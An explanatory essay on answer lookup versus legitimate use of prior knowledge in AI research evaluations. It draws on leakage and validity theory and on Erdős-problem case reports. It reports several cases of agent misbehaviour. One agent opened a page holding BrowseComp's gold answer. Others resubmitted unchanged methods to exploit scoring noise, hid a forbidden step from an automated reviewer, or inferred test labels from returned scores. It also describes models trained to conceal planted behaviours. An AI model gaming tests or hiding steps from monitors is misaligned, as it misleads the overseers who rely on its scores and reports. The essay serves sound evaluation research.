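# Where legitimate use of prior knowledge ends and answer lookup begins in research evaluations

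## Why finding an existing answer can be good research or a spoiled test

A research evaluation tests how well an AI agent does a research task. The testers score its work against an outcome that they already know or can check. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a command line or web search, reads the results, and decides what to do next. A record of the outcome often already exists, perhaps in a file on the test machine, a published paper, or the model's training text, and the agent may come across it.

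Researchers build on existing results all the time, so a test that forbade all use of them would hardly be a test of research. But an agent that copies the recorded answer hasn't shown that it can do research. It is difficult to tell where the use of prior knowledge ends and answer lookup begins. Prior knowledge covers the facts, methods and results that existed before the attempt, whether the agent remembers them or finds them in sources. Answer lookup means getting the scored answer from a source that would not be available in the real work the test is meant to represent.

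Marcel Grossmann's literature search for Albert Einstein is a clear example of putting an existing result to good use. In August 1912 Einstein returned to Zurich with an idea for extending relativity but without the mathematics to carry it out. He turned to Grossmann, a university friend who had become professor of geometry at the city's Polytechnic. In a passage quoted in *Genesis of general relativity* (2012), Einstein later recalled that Grossmann "looked through the literature" and soon discovered that Riemann, Ricci and Levi-Civita had already solved the mathematical problem. *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity* lists what Grossmann found: Riemann's work on n-dimensional manifolds, Christoffel's 1869 paper on quadratic differential forms, and the "absolute differential calculus" of Ricci and Levi-Civita. These works supplied the mathematics for the theory, but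 Einstein still had to find the field equation, which took him until late 1915. Grossmann named his sources at the start of the mathematical part of their joint paper, as *Einstein Against Singularities* (2024) recounts.

Failing to look for an existing answer can be worse than looking one up. *Meta-research evaluating redundancy and use of systematic reviews when planning new studies* cites a 1992 analysis by Lau and colleagues, who combined the results of clinical trials in date order. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown a consistent reduction in deaths. Researchers ran 25 more trials through 1988, with another 34,542 patients, and these did little except narrow the margin of error. *Justification of research using systematic reviews continues to be inconsistent* calls this kind of redundancy unethical, unscientific and costly. *The Bridge Building Model* includes Chalmers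 and Glasziou's rule that nobody should do new research on a question that existing evidence can answer satisfactorily. The same failure does less harm in mathematics. *Eigenvectors from eigenvalues* (2019) traces one linear algebra identity through more than two dozen references and counts about half a dozen independent rediscoveries. The notation varied so much between appearances that ordinary search engines were little help in finding the earlier ones.

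An agent described in *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) spoiled a test question by finding its recorded answer. The question came from BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can track down obscure facts by browsing the web. The agent noted in its reasoning that an entry on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, "might contain the answer directly", and then opened the page. The page held a BrowseComp record with the name "Chikwe" in several fields, including one labelled as the gold answer. The agent wrote that the entry gave it the answer, so the result doesn't show whether it can track down an obscure fact.

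### What a score has to support

The record on that page was part of BrowseComp's answer key (also called the ground truth), the set of correct answers evaluators use to score an agent. The answer key is part of a testbed, which consists of the task, data, tools and scoring prepared for the agent's test.

A testbed can leave the library open while keeping the answer key shut. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to cure other language models of ten faults, among them deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). Four agents first survey the published methods. Five more then read the survey, search the web afresh, propose a training method, write it up, train the faulty model for about half an hour, and send the result to a separate evaluator. For each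 benchmark *b*, meaning a fixed set of test items with its own scoring, the evaluator computes

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is the highest score possible. A result of 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect score. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method that leaves any one of them at its starting level gets zero overall. They know which benchmarks count, but they see no test items, and a monitoring model reads each program before it runs and rejects any that uses benchmark data.

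These agents relied heavily on other people's work. Anthropic reports that 98% of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Yet the gains were evidently real, because for all ten faults the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the experimenters had never shown to the agents.

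Testers usually want to know how an agent will do on work that nobody has done yet, and they use the items in a test to estimate this. They seldom care about the particular items. In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions.

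Looking up answers makes benchmark accuracy a worse estimate of how an agent would do on similar problems without published answers. Suppose an agent faces 100 problems, solves 40 by its own work, and copies the answers to 20 more that it could not have solved. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%, but the best guess for its accuracy on similar problems without published answers is 40%. A bigger test doesn't help if the agent can copy answers at the same rate, because the margin of error shrinks around 60%.

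All this assumes that someone has decided what the test is supposed to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that people treat scores as compact summaries of a model's capabilities and use them to make decisions about adoption and research priorities. A benchmark has construct validity, a term from the social sciences, if it measures the concept it claims to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which slightly less than half were published without any argument or evidence for their construct validity. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition. Without a definition, an evaluator has little basis for deciding whether a model that found an existing answer did the task or avoided it.

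### Six routes to one hidden behaviour

Tests of alignment auditing show the problem well. Alignment auditing is the work of searching an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviour. To test how well an agent does it, designers plant a behaviour in a language model by training, and the agent has to discover what it is. It could arrive at the right answer in at least six ways:

- (A) It reads a paper on an auditing technique and applies the technique to the model.
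- (B) It reads a survey of behaviours that researchers commonly plant in such models and tests for each one.
- (C) It finds the designers' own paper on this very model.
- (D) It opens the file that holds the answer.
- (E) It recalls the answer from its training, without searching.
- (F) It finds a report by an earlier agent that investigated the same model.

The set-up is close to a real one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent questions a model, writing about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) in the process, and then makes ten predictions. It succeeds if a grading model finds the true behaviour among the ten. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with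 ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best added tool.

Route A is plainly research. Several of the tools in AuditBench come from earlier papers, including a trick that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025. When a model is prompted to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, it may reveal things it has learned to conceal as an assistant. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely found it with plain chat access. With a version of the trick that generates many prompts automatically, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The model had started writing messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then asked how it treated people from different laboratories. Knowing the trick did not give the agent the answer. Route D is plainly lookup, and an agent that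 took it might have no idea how to question a model.

The other four routes are harder to judge, and each has, or could easily have, a counterpart in practice. Lists of candidates, as in route B, are a normal tool of diagnosis, though their worth in a test depends on how closely the designers kept to the usual candidates. For route C, the appendix to *AuditBench* prints all 14 behaviours in one table, and each behaviour belongs to four of the 56 models. An agent that had read the table could submit the same ten behaviours as its ten predictions for every model and be right about 40 models, or 71%, without questioning any of them. That is higher than the best tool's score, and nobody could tell from the percentage alone how the agent had reached it. But an auditor examining a real model would be careless not to read what its makers had published about it.

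Route E, answering from memory, leaves no trace in a search log. Pang and colleagues gave BrowseComp questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with no web access and no files, and it answered up to 28% of them correctly. Openly released models of one family averaged 1.5%. BrowseComp's designers wanted to measure search, which an answer from memory does not test, although nobody faults experts for answering that way.

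Experimenters already treat route F in opposite ways. Pang and colleagues class it as leakage when an agent opens another agent's stored log and finds the answer there. By leakage they mean that the solver receives information about the target that it would not have in real use. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a shared forum and a leaderboard so that each could read what the others had tried and extend their code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, did much the same for agents studying how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Agents share methods and results through these forums, whereas the stored log contained a finished answer. A report on a hidden behaviour could easily contain both kinds of information.

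Attempts to sort such cases rely mainly on three criteria. The first is provenance, which is where a piece of information came from, and especially whether somebody derived it from the test itself. The second is task intent, which is what the evaluator meant the task to require and measure, whether or not the instructions include it. The third is whether the agent's success carries over to cases that have no published answer. All three criteria give the same result for routes A and D, so those two are easy to classify.

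### An invalid score and a badly behaved agent

People who argue about these cases often conflate whether the score is valid with whether the agent did something wrong. Definitions of cheating also differ on this point. Hamin and Edelman, writing for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in November 2025, define it by the harm to the measurement, while the UK's AI Security Institute, according to CyberScoop, defines it by actions that are out of scope or against the rules. NIST separates the two questions. It holds that a measurement's validity depends on whether the evaluator's intent was breached, even if the model didn't understand that intent, and it treats a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions as an important but separate issue.

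A score can become invalid without anyone being at fault. For example, an agent might run an ordinary search and get a results page whose preview text happens to include a line from the answer key.

An agent can also seek out answer-key information and gain nothing from it. In the logs that Pang and colleagues examined, one agent found a public bug report in which someone had pointed out that a BrowseComp answer should read "Tobias Smollett", not "Tobias Smollet". The agent repeated the correction in its reasoning, but the grader still marked its final answer wrong, for reasons that are unclear from the log. Another agent guessed that its question came from a dataset, searched for the exact wording, and found a record with the answer "1988-96". It had found those years in independent sources earlier in the run, so the record may not have contributed to its correct answer. Pang and colleagues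 therefore treat retrieving an answer and getting a correct score as two separate facts about a run.

The misbehaviour that Chen and colleagues caught divides in the same way. They monitored 1,601 runs and threw out the 2.4% that showed cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score from random variation in the scoring, which inflates the result without any answer lookup. Others had concealed a forbidden step from the automated reviewer, which is a fault in conduct whether or not it affects the score.

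Wen and colleagues ran into a case that the two definitions would handle differently. They had removed all labels from their agents' working environment and scored predictions on a remote server, but the agents still worked out some test labels from the returned scores. None of the researchers had predicted this. A definition based on written rules copes badly with unforeseen moves because nobody will have written a rule against them, but the lack of a rule doesn't affect whether the score is valid.

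The two questions also call for different evidence. To judge a score, an evaluator has to trace how the information reached the agent and, ideally, rerun the item with that path closed. Judging conduct requires the exact instructions and any evidence in the agent's reasoning of how it interpreted them. Conduct still matters to the measurement when evaluators compare models. If one model uses a loophole and another does not, then, as NIST observes, the comparison in effect penalises the model that kept closer to the intent of its instructions.

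## Theories of what information a solver may use

Data miners encountered answer lookup long before anyone tested language-model agents. In data mining, a program learns from past records how to predict a target, such as which patients will fall ill. Sometimes it predicts suspiciously well because the records contain traces of the answer. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich set out the standard theory of this problem in *Leakage in Data Mining* (2011) and a longer journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (2012). They define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from", and they devote most of the theory to explaining what "legitimately" means.

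### Legitimate inputs

Let *y* be the target, and let legit{*y*} be the set of inputs that a solver may use to infer it. An input belongs to the set if the people who need the prediction could observe that input for the purpose of making it. A model is free of leakage when every input *x* that it uses satisfies

*x* ∈ legit{*y*}

One rule applies to every problem: *y* ∉ legit{*y*}, so a solver may never use the target itself to infer the target. Other rules depend on the problem. For forecasts, the main one is the "no time machine" requirement, under which every input must come from before the target:

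legit{*y*} ⊆ {*x* : time of *x* < time of *y*}

An input that postdates the target is always illegitimate, but one that predates it isn't necessarily legitimate.

To apply these rules, whoever collects the data first tags each record with what it may legitimately help predict. The modeller then uses the tags to build the training examples. Each example may contain only inputs that are legitimate for its own target, and the modeller leaves out anything that is illegitimate for the targets later used to evaluate the model. Kaufman and colleagues call this a learn-predict separation because nothing from the prediction stage gets back into the learning stage.

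A computer can enforce much of this when records are dated. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) describes a procedure for predicting students' results from their online course logs. For each cutoff date *t*, the procedure cuts every source of records at *t* before combining any of them. It then checks the latest record date in each group of inputs and halts if that date falls after *t*. The strict setting also drops records whose timestamps cannot guarantee that they were available by *t*. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, treats the same requirement as a formal property of trading systems, that future information must not influence the present decision. Fonseca prefers this to software that searches for leaks, because failing to find a leak does not certify that there is none.

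Dates are much less useful in a research evaluation, where the answer usually exists before the agent starts. A behaviour hidden in a language model, for example, dates from the model's training. A rule allowing only information from before that date would ban every auditing technique published since, yet permit an answer key the designers wrote before training. Testers can pretend that the date is earlier and limit the agent's searches to match, but someone still has to choose that date.

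Some of the best early examples of leakage come from public contests. In the Social Network Challenge of 2011, the organisers took a map of who was linked to whom on a website, removed the names, and asked entrants to predict missing links. The winning team, which included the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, worked out that the map came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, matched many of the anonymous accounts to real ones, and looked up the links. Kaufman and colleagues regard this use of outside sources as defeating the organisers' implied goal, which was presumably to find better ways of predicting links.

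In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 fields and found leakage in all of them, affecting 294 papers. They divide the errors into eight types in three classes.

In four of the types, researchers fail to keep training and test data apart. They may have no separate test set, process the training and test sets together, choose the model's inputs after looking at both, or leave copies of the same record in both. Training-time contamination of a language model is much like this last error, with test questions or answers appearing somewhere in an enormous training set.

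Another class covers inputs that the model should not have. In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient was taking drugs for it. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, adds the example of a tool sold by the American company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics.

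In the remaining three types of leakage, the test cases differ from the cases the researchers draw conclusions about. In the first, temporal leakage, the model trains on data from later than the test data. In the second, the training and test cases are related, as when images of the same patient appear in both. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted a leak of this sort that let agents look up a target instead of predicting it. In the third, the researchers choose an unrepresentative test set, as in a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest. Earlier writers didn't count this as leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan do because it too creates spurious correlations and makes a model look better than it is.

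The preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), listed 329 affected papers, 35 more than the published version. It counted all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer security review, whereas the running list that Kapoor and Narayanan keep at Princeton University counts 16 and 22. By May 2024 that list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, 156 of them from a single review of legal prediction. These figures are counts, not rates. Kapoor and Narayanan call their results a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews examined only what the papers reported, without checking the code.

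Leakage can produce an entire finding. Four papers in leading political science journals claimed that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used stand-ins for civil war as inputs. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models no longer had a substantial advantage.

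The theory doesn't specify which inputs are legitimate, which is a large gap. Kapoor and Narayanan subdivide their other two classes but not this one, because the judgement requires knowledge of the field and varies with the problem. They give two reasons for excluding blood pressure drugs: doctors would not have the information for a new patient, and if they did, the prediction would be trivial. Only the first reason concerns what people can observe. The second concerns what makes the task worth setting, and the legitimacy relation has no term for that. Practitioners face the same difficulty with their own knowledge. *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020), from the fellowship programme Data Science for Social Good (DSSG), calls it a "gray area" when analysts build their domain knowledge of later events into a model.

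Route C, reading the designers' paper on the model, falls into this gap because the paper passes the availability test but makes the task trivial.

### What a score is evidence for

The psychologist Samuel Messick, in his chapter on educational testing, *Validity* (1989), argued that validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support how people interpret and act on test scores, rather than a property of the test itself. The same exam can therefore be valid for one purpose but not for another.

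Messick described two faults a test can have. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. A mathematics exam written in difficult English has the second fault, because good mathematicians who read slowly lose marks. The second fault can also raise scores. Messick called this construct-irrelevant easiness, and his example is a clue in a question's wording that lets people answer correctly without the skill being tested. An answer key that an agent can access fits this description well.

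A test designer who corrects one of the two faults risks introducing the other. Allowing web access makes the test easier for reasons unrelated to research ability, but blocking it removes literature search from a test meant to measure research. A designer who worries only about cheating is likely to overlook the second problem.

Michael Kane turned Messick's idea into something closer to a procedure. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he asks testers to write down every inference between a candidate's performance and the decision that someone will base on it, and then to look for evidence for each. Consider an agent that finds the hidden behaviour in 58% of AuditBench runs. To conclude that it should audit real models, an evaluator has to make four inferences:

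- The grading model recognised correct predictions, so 58% is the right score for these runs. Kane calls this inference scoring.
- The agent would do about as well on other test models of the same kind (generalisation).
- It would also do about as well on real models, whose faults nobody planted (extrapolation).
- That level of success is good enough for the job (decision).

Suppose the agent had read the published table of all 14 behaviours. The scoring inference still holds, because the predictions scored as correct are correct. The generalisation inference also holds, as long as the other test models have behaviours from the same table. The extrapolation inference fails, because no such table exists for a real model. Kane's scheme therefore places the problem in extrapolation, which explains why repeating the test on more models of the same kind would not reveal it.

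What a score shows depends on what information the solver may use, as with open-book and closed-book exams. Suppose an exam asks medical students for the safe dose of a drug. A good closed-book score supports the claim that they will remember the dose in an emergency, while a good open-book score supports the claim that they can find the right table in a handbook and read it properly. Both abilities are worth testing. If a student smuggles the handbook into the closed-book exam, the score is worthless as evidence of memory, although it may be fair evidence of skill with handbooks. In BrowseComp, by contrast, which tests search, an answer from memory does not support the intended claim.

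Critics complain that this approach gives testers too much freedom. If a score needs only a defensible interpretation, a tester with a spoiled score can keep it by claiming that it shows something more modest. For example, an agent that copied the answer key did show that it could obtain correct answers from the files on that machine. Kane accepts that modest claims need less evidence than ambitious ones, so he cannot rule this out. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden give a stricter definition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. If scores differ because some agents had access to the answer file, the test does not meet this definition for research ability, however the tester interprets the scores.

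The stricter definition doesn't settle the disputed cases, despite its appeal, because someone still has to decide whether research ability includes finding a published answer. Evaluators can also easily limit the freedom that critics dislike by stating the intended interpretation before the test, so that they can't quietly weaken their claim afterwards.

### Facts that were already known

In a related debate, philosophers of science have argued over whether a theory can gain support from a fact that was already known when the theory was proposed. One tradition gave most of the credit to predictions of unknown facts, since anyone can invent a theory to fit known ones. In *Why did Einstein's Programme supersede Lorentz's?* (1973), Elie Zahar proposed instead that a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theory was built to solve, regardless of when it was discovered.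 Philosophers now call this use-novelty.

Mercury's orbit is the standard example. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the planet's closest point to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newtonian theory predicts. In November 1915 Einstein derived this excess, about 43 seconds of arc per century, from general relativity. The theory contained no number he could adjust to produce the result. On Zahar's account, the old fact therefore supports the new theory as strongly as a fresh discovery would have.

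John Worrall, who developed the idea over several decades, emphasized adjustable numbers. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light. A physicist can find it by measuring the spacing of the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The physicist can't then claim that this spacing confirms the theory, because the theory would have accommodated almost any spacing. But the physicist can also use the wavelength to predict the result from a different apparatus, and if that prediction is right, it does confirm the theory.

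Applied to research agents, this idea implies that a test isn't spoiled merely because a published answer exists. If an agent analyses the data and reports an effect that agrees with a ten-year-old paper, and the paper had no influence on its analysis, the agreement is good evidence that it can do such analyses. The agreement is very weak evidence if the agent read the paper first and adjusted its analysis until the numbers matched. Worrall's treatment of the sodium lamp also suggests that an agent that calibrates its method on three published values, and then gets seven others right without having seen them, deserves credit for the seven.

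Use-novelty depends on how a theory was developed, which can be hard to establish. Einstein and Michele Besso had already calculated Mercury's motion in 1913 from an earlier version of general relativity, and got only 18 seconds of arc. Einstein later cited this failure as one reason for abandoning that version. So the known figure helped him choose between theories, though he never fitted a number to it. Worrall can answer that only the fitting matters. Evaluators have a harder version of this problem, because a log shows which pages an agent opened but not how its training text influenced its analysis.

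A deeper objection is that using a fact twice, to build a conclusion and then to support it, is sometimes fine. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), the philosopher Deborah Mayo imagines a teacher who calculates a class's average test score from every student's score. The teacher's conclusion comes entirely from the data, and the data support it as well as any data could. Mayo thinks what matters is whether the procedure would probably have exposed the conclusion if it were false. Calculating an average meets this standard, but adjusting a theory until it fits the data often doesn't.

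Mayo's question is more useful for evaluating agents. An agent asked for the class average has to read the students' scores. If it instead copies the average from the teacher's summary sheet, its correct answer is poor evidence that it can calculate an average, because it would have given the same answer even if it couldn't add. Asking Mayo's question rules out this copying but still allows the use of data, whereas a blanket ban on using known facts would rule out both.

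### Credit for what others have told us

Zahar and Worrall asked what a success proves. Epistemologists have asked whether a person deserves credit for a success when someone else supplied the answer. John Greco is among those who hold that knowledge is an achievement, so a person who knows something deserves credit for getting it right. Lackey (2008) describes Greco's version of this view in *Knowledge and credit* before attacking it. On that version, people deserve credit when their own reliable faculties are the most salient part of what causes their true belief. The view accounts for why a lucky guess isn't knowledge, just as a beginner who makes one long-range basketball shot by luck doesn't deserve the credit a star would.

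Jennifer Lackey had already rejected this view in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007). In her main counterexample, a visitor named Morris gets off the train in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passerby, who has lived in Chicago all her life, correctly tells him it is two blocks east. Lackey says that Morris now knows where the tower is, but that the passerby's knowledge of the city explains why he is right, and his own abilities have little to do with it.

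Greco replies that a person who learns from others must be good at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. If Morris has that ability, his success is partly due to it, and if he lacks it, he doesn't know where the tower is. Lackey thinks the reply fails however demanding the ability is. If Morris only needs to avoid drunks and people who place the tower in France, the ability is real but barely explains why he has the right street. If he has to distinguish honest and competent strangers from plausible liars, hardly anyone could do it, and most of what people learn from strangers and schoolteachers would no longer count as knowledge. Her example is that few of us could tell if a neighbour on a plane were lying when she said she was a nurse named Amanda.

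Greco also argues that a person who succeeds with others' help still deserves some credit, as long as his own efforts and abilities are "appropriately involved". Lackey responds with the example of Fiona, who drives through a district full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. Fiona's good eyesight explains her true belief far better than Morris's efforts explain his. Yet defenders of the credit view deny that she knows, because she would have been fooled almost anywhere else along the road. Lackey argues that any standard of credit loose enough to include Morris must also include Fiona.

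The best reply to Lackey is probably that "credit" has two meanings. *Two problems of easy credit* (2009), by Wayne Riggs, separates credit as praise from credit as attributability, which only requires that the success be traceable to the person. Morris has done nothing to praise, but his being right might still be attributable to him, which makes it less odd to say that he deserves credit. This reply doesn't fully escape the dilemma, because Riggs still needs an account of attributability that includes Morris and leaves out Fiona.

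An evaluator can use the dispute over what knowledge is without settling it. Morris's case shows that a solver can have the right answer, and even know it, while somebody else's ability explains the success. The same is true of an agent that copies an answer key, so asking whether it "really knew" the answer doesn't help an evaluator. Greco's point about sources explains why other kinds of borrowing deserve more credit. When Grossmann searched the literature for Einstein, he had to recognise that work by several mathematicians, none of whom was writing about gravity, solved a physicist's problem. His own expertise explains a large part of that success, whereas opening a file called "answers" takes no comparable judgement.

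An agent that trusts the first dataset it finds will do well in a testbed where the designers supplied only clean data, just as Fiona's eyesight would serve her well in a district with only real barns. The ability is genuine, but it works only in certain environments. Evaluators therefore need to compare the test environment with the one where the agent will work.

### How much lookup distorts a score

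A short calculation makes the comparison exact. Suppose that an agent solves a share *p* of tasks when it cannot find an answer, and a larger share *q* when it can. Answers are findable for a share *L* of the tasks in the test and a share *M* of the tasks in real use. The test score is then

score = (1 − *L*)*p* + *Lq* = *p* + *L*(*q* − *p*)

and the agent's success in real use is *p* + *M*(*q* − *p*). Subtracting one from the other gives the amount by which the test overstates real performance:

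excess = (*L* − *M*)(*q* − *p*)

With the invented values *p* = 0.40, *q* = 0.95, *L* = 0.10 and *M* = 0.04, the test score is 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.455. Real performance is 0.40 + 0.04 × 0.55 = 0.422. The test score exceeds real performance by 0.06 × 0.55 = 0.033, or about three percentage points.

The calculation assumes that tasks with findable answers are as hard as the others, and that *p* and *q* are the same in the test as in real use. If so, lookup inflates the score only to the extent that findable answers are more common in the test than in real use. If half the tasks in both settings had findable answers, the agent would score 0.675 in both, and the test would be accurate despite extensive lookup. The score can also be too low. If the testers block every source, so that *L* = 0 while *M* stays at 0.04, the score is 0.40, which understates real performance by 0.022.

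Provenance also matters in the formula. *M* is zero for a source that comes from the test itself, such as an answer key, because real tasks don't come with answer keys, so every success gained from that source is excess. If all the findable answers in the illustration came from leaked keys and nothing was findable in real use, the excess would rise to 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.055. Researchers can find published theorems in their own work, though, so *M* for a theorem may be close to *L* or even above it.

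Real evaluations will often break the assumptions. Tasks with published answers may well be easier than average, since somebody has already solved them. Suppose the agent could solve 60% of those tasks unaided and 40% of the rest. The score and the excess don't change, because the agent still solves 95% of the findable tasks with help. But only 0.06 × 0.35 = 0.021 of the excess comes from lookup. The other 0.012 comes from the test having too many easy tasks, and it would remain even if the evaluator blocked lookup.

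The assumption that *q* is the same in both settings is more doubtful. An answer key holds the exact answer the scorer accepts, whereas a researcher who finds a relevant paper has to check it and adapt it to the problem. If found answers raise success only to 0.70 in real use, real performance in the illustration falls to 0.412 and the excess grows to 0.043. Even if *L* and *M* were both 0.10, the test would overstate real performance by 0.025. So for the test to match real performance, answers have to be equally easy to use in both settings as well as equally common.

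Small excesses can still reverse a comparison between agents. A second imaginary agent solves 43% of tasks unaided but seldom exploits a findable answer, so its *q* is only 0.45. With *L* = 0.10 and *M* = 0.04 as before, it scores 0.432 in the test, below the first agent's 0.455. In real use it achieves about 0.431 and the first agent 0.422, so the test ranks the worse agent first.

All this assumes that the evaluator wants to predict success in real use, including lookup. An evaluator who wants to know how the agent would do on unsolved problems needs only *p*. For that purpose, *M* is zero for every source, theorems as well as answer keys, and the score of 0.455 is 0.055 too high. The arithmetic can't be used to determine which question is the right one, and Messick and Kane would have the evaluator decide that before the test begins.

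## Case reports from science: literature finds, rediscoveries and disputed credit

Scientists also face a version of this problem outside evaluations. Nobody has an answer key for an unsolved problem, so when an AI system produces a result, it may take hours or months for someone to notice that it was already published. The best-documented cases come from the thousands of questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in papers and letters before his death in 1996.

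In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing these problems on a website, because he found it hard to tell which had solutions and which people had forgotten. He hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved", though some of the solutions were already years old.

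### Ten problems "listed as open"

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke announced that a search with OpenAI's model GPT-5 had found answers to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and partial answers to eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then claimed that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post.

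Sellke and Weil were describing the same ten finds. Sellke's wording was accurate, provided that readers knew what "open" means on Bloom's site. According to The Decoder, Bloom explained that it means only that he personally doesn't know of a solution. Weil presented the problems' status on the site as their status in mathematics.

The finds were still useful, because a published solution does little good if the people working on the problem don't know it exists. Some of these solutions were hard to find. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* gives the example of Problem 1043, which Christian Pommerenke settled on page 7 of a 1961 paper. The full solution requires combining a theorem from that paper with Pommerenke's earlier work, and someone searching for the wording of Erdős's question could easily have missed it.

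Failed searches were also useful. Bloom and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, began posting reports that GPT-5 and other models had searched for a solution to a given problem and found none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) calls such a report a "soft certificate" that the published literature is unlikely to contain a solution. François Charton, an engineer at the AI mathematics company AxiomMath, told Physics World that language models "have proven their worth at literature search".

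Two months later, a more carefully worded announcement also proved wrong. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, writing that "to the best of our knowledge" it was the first time a language model had, by itself, solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had now fallen for this twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. Unlike Weil, who had overstated what GPT-5 did, Barreto had hedged his claim properly, but he hadn't searched well enough to support it.

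### Seven hundred problems and thirteen answers

Google DeepMind had already run a much larger search, described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The team gave all 700 problems then marked "open" on Bloom's site to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model. Aletheia checks its own proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and 212 of its responses passed as potentially correct. Human mathematicians then reviewed these and judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. They could not give a clear verdict on the other 12.

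But 50 of the 63 correct solutions answered the wrong question. Aletheia had read the problem in a way that Erdős didn't intend, which often made it trivial. That left 13 meaningful answers, which Feng and colleagues sort into four groups:

| Group | What Aletheia produced | Problem numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | The first known solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial solution | The first known answer to one part of a problem | 654, 1040 |
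| Independent rediscovery | A solution of its own, which humans later found in print | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | A published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Nine of the 13 answers therefore already existed. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were hard. They don't think any of the four new results would merit a research paper on its own, and they put some at the level of student exercises.

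The longest and hardest part of the work was checking whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. The team at one stage counted nine new solutions, but the count later fell to four. Some were ruled out after the team showed its results privately to outside experts, and others after publication. *From Solvers to Research* still lists five new solutions and eight old ones, presumably from a version before the last correction. No solution was ruled out because of a mathematical error. Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof, would not have caught these problems because it does not test whether a proof is new.

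The rediscoveries worried Feng and colleagues most. They read Aletheia's reasoning to make sure it had not taken its solution directly from the published one. But the model could still have learned the solution in training, from the original paper or another text that repeated it. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces someone's work from its training without acknowledging it.

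Problem 397 shows how hard this is to detect. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof-checking system called Aristotle, later found the same one. Then someone noticed that the problem closely resembled one from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) treats the two as the same problem. The models may have agreed because both had trained on the olympiad solution, or because the counterexample is so simple that any competent solver would find it.

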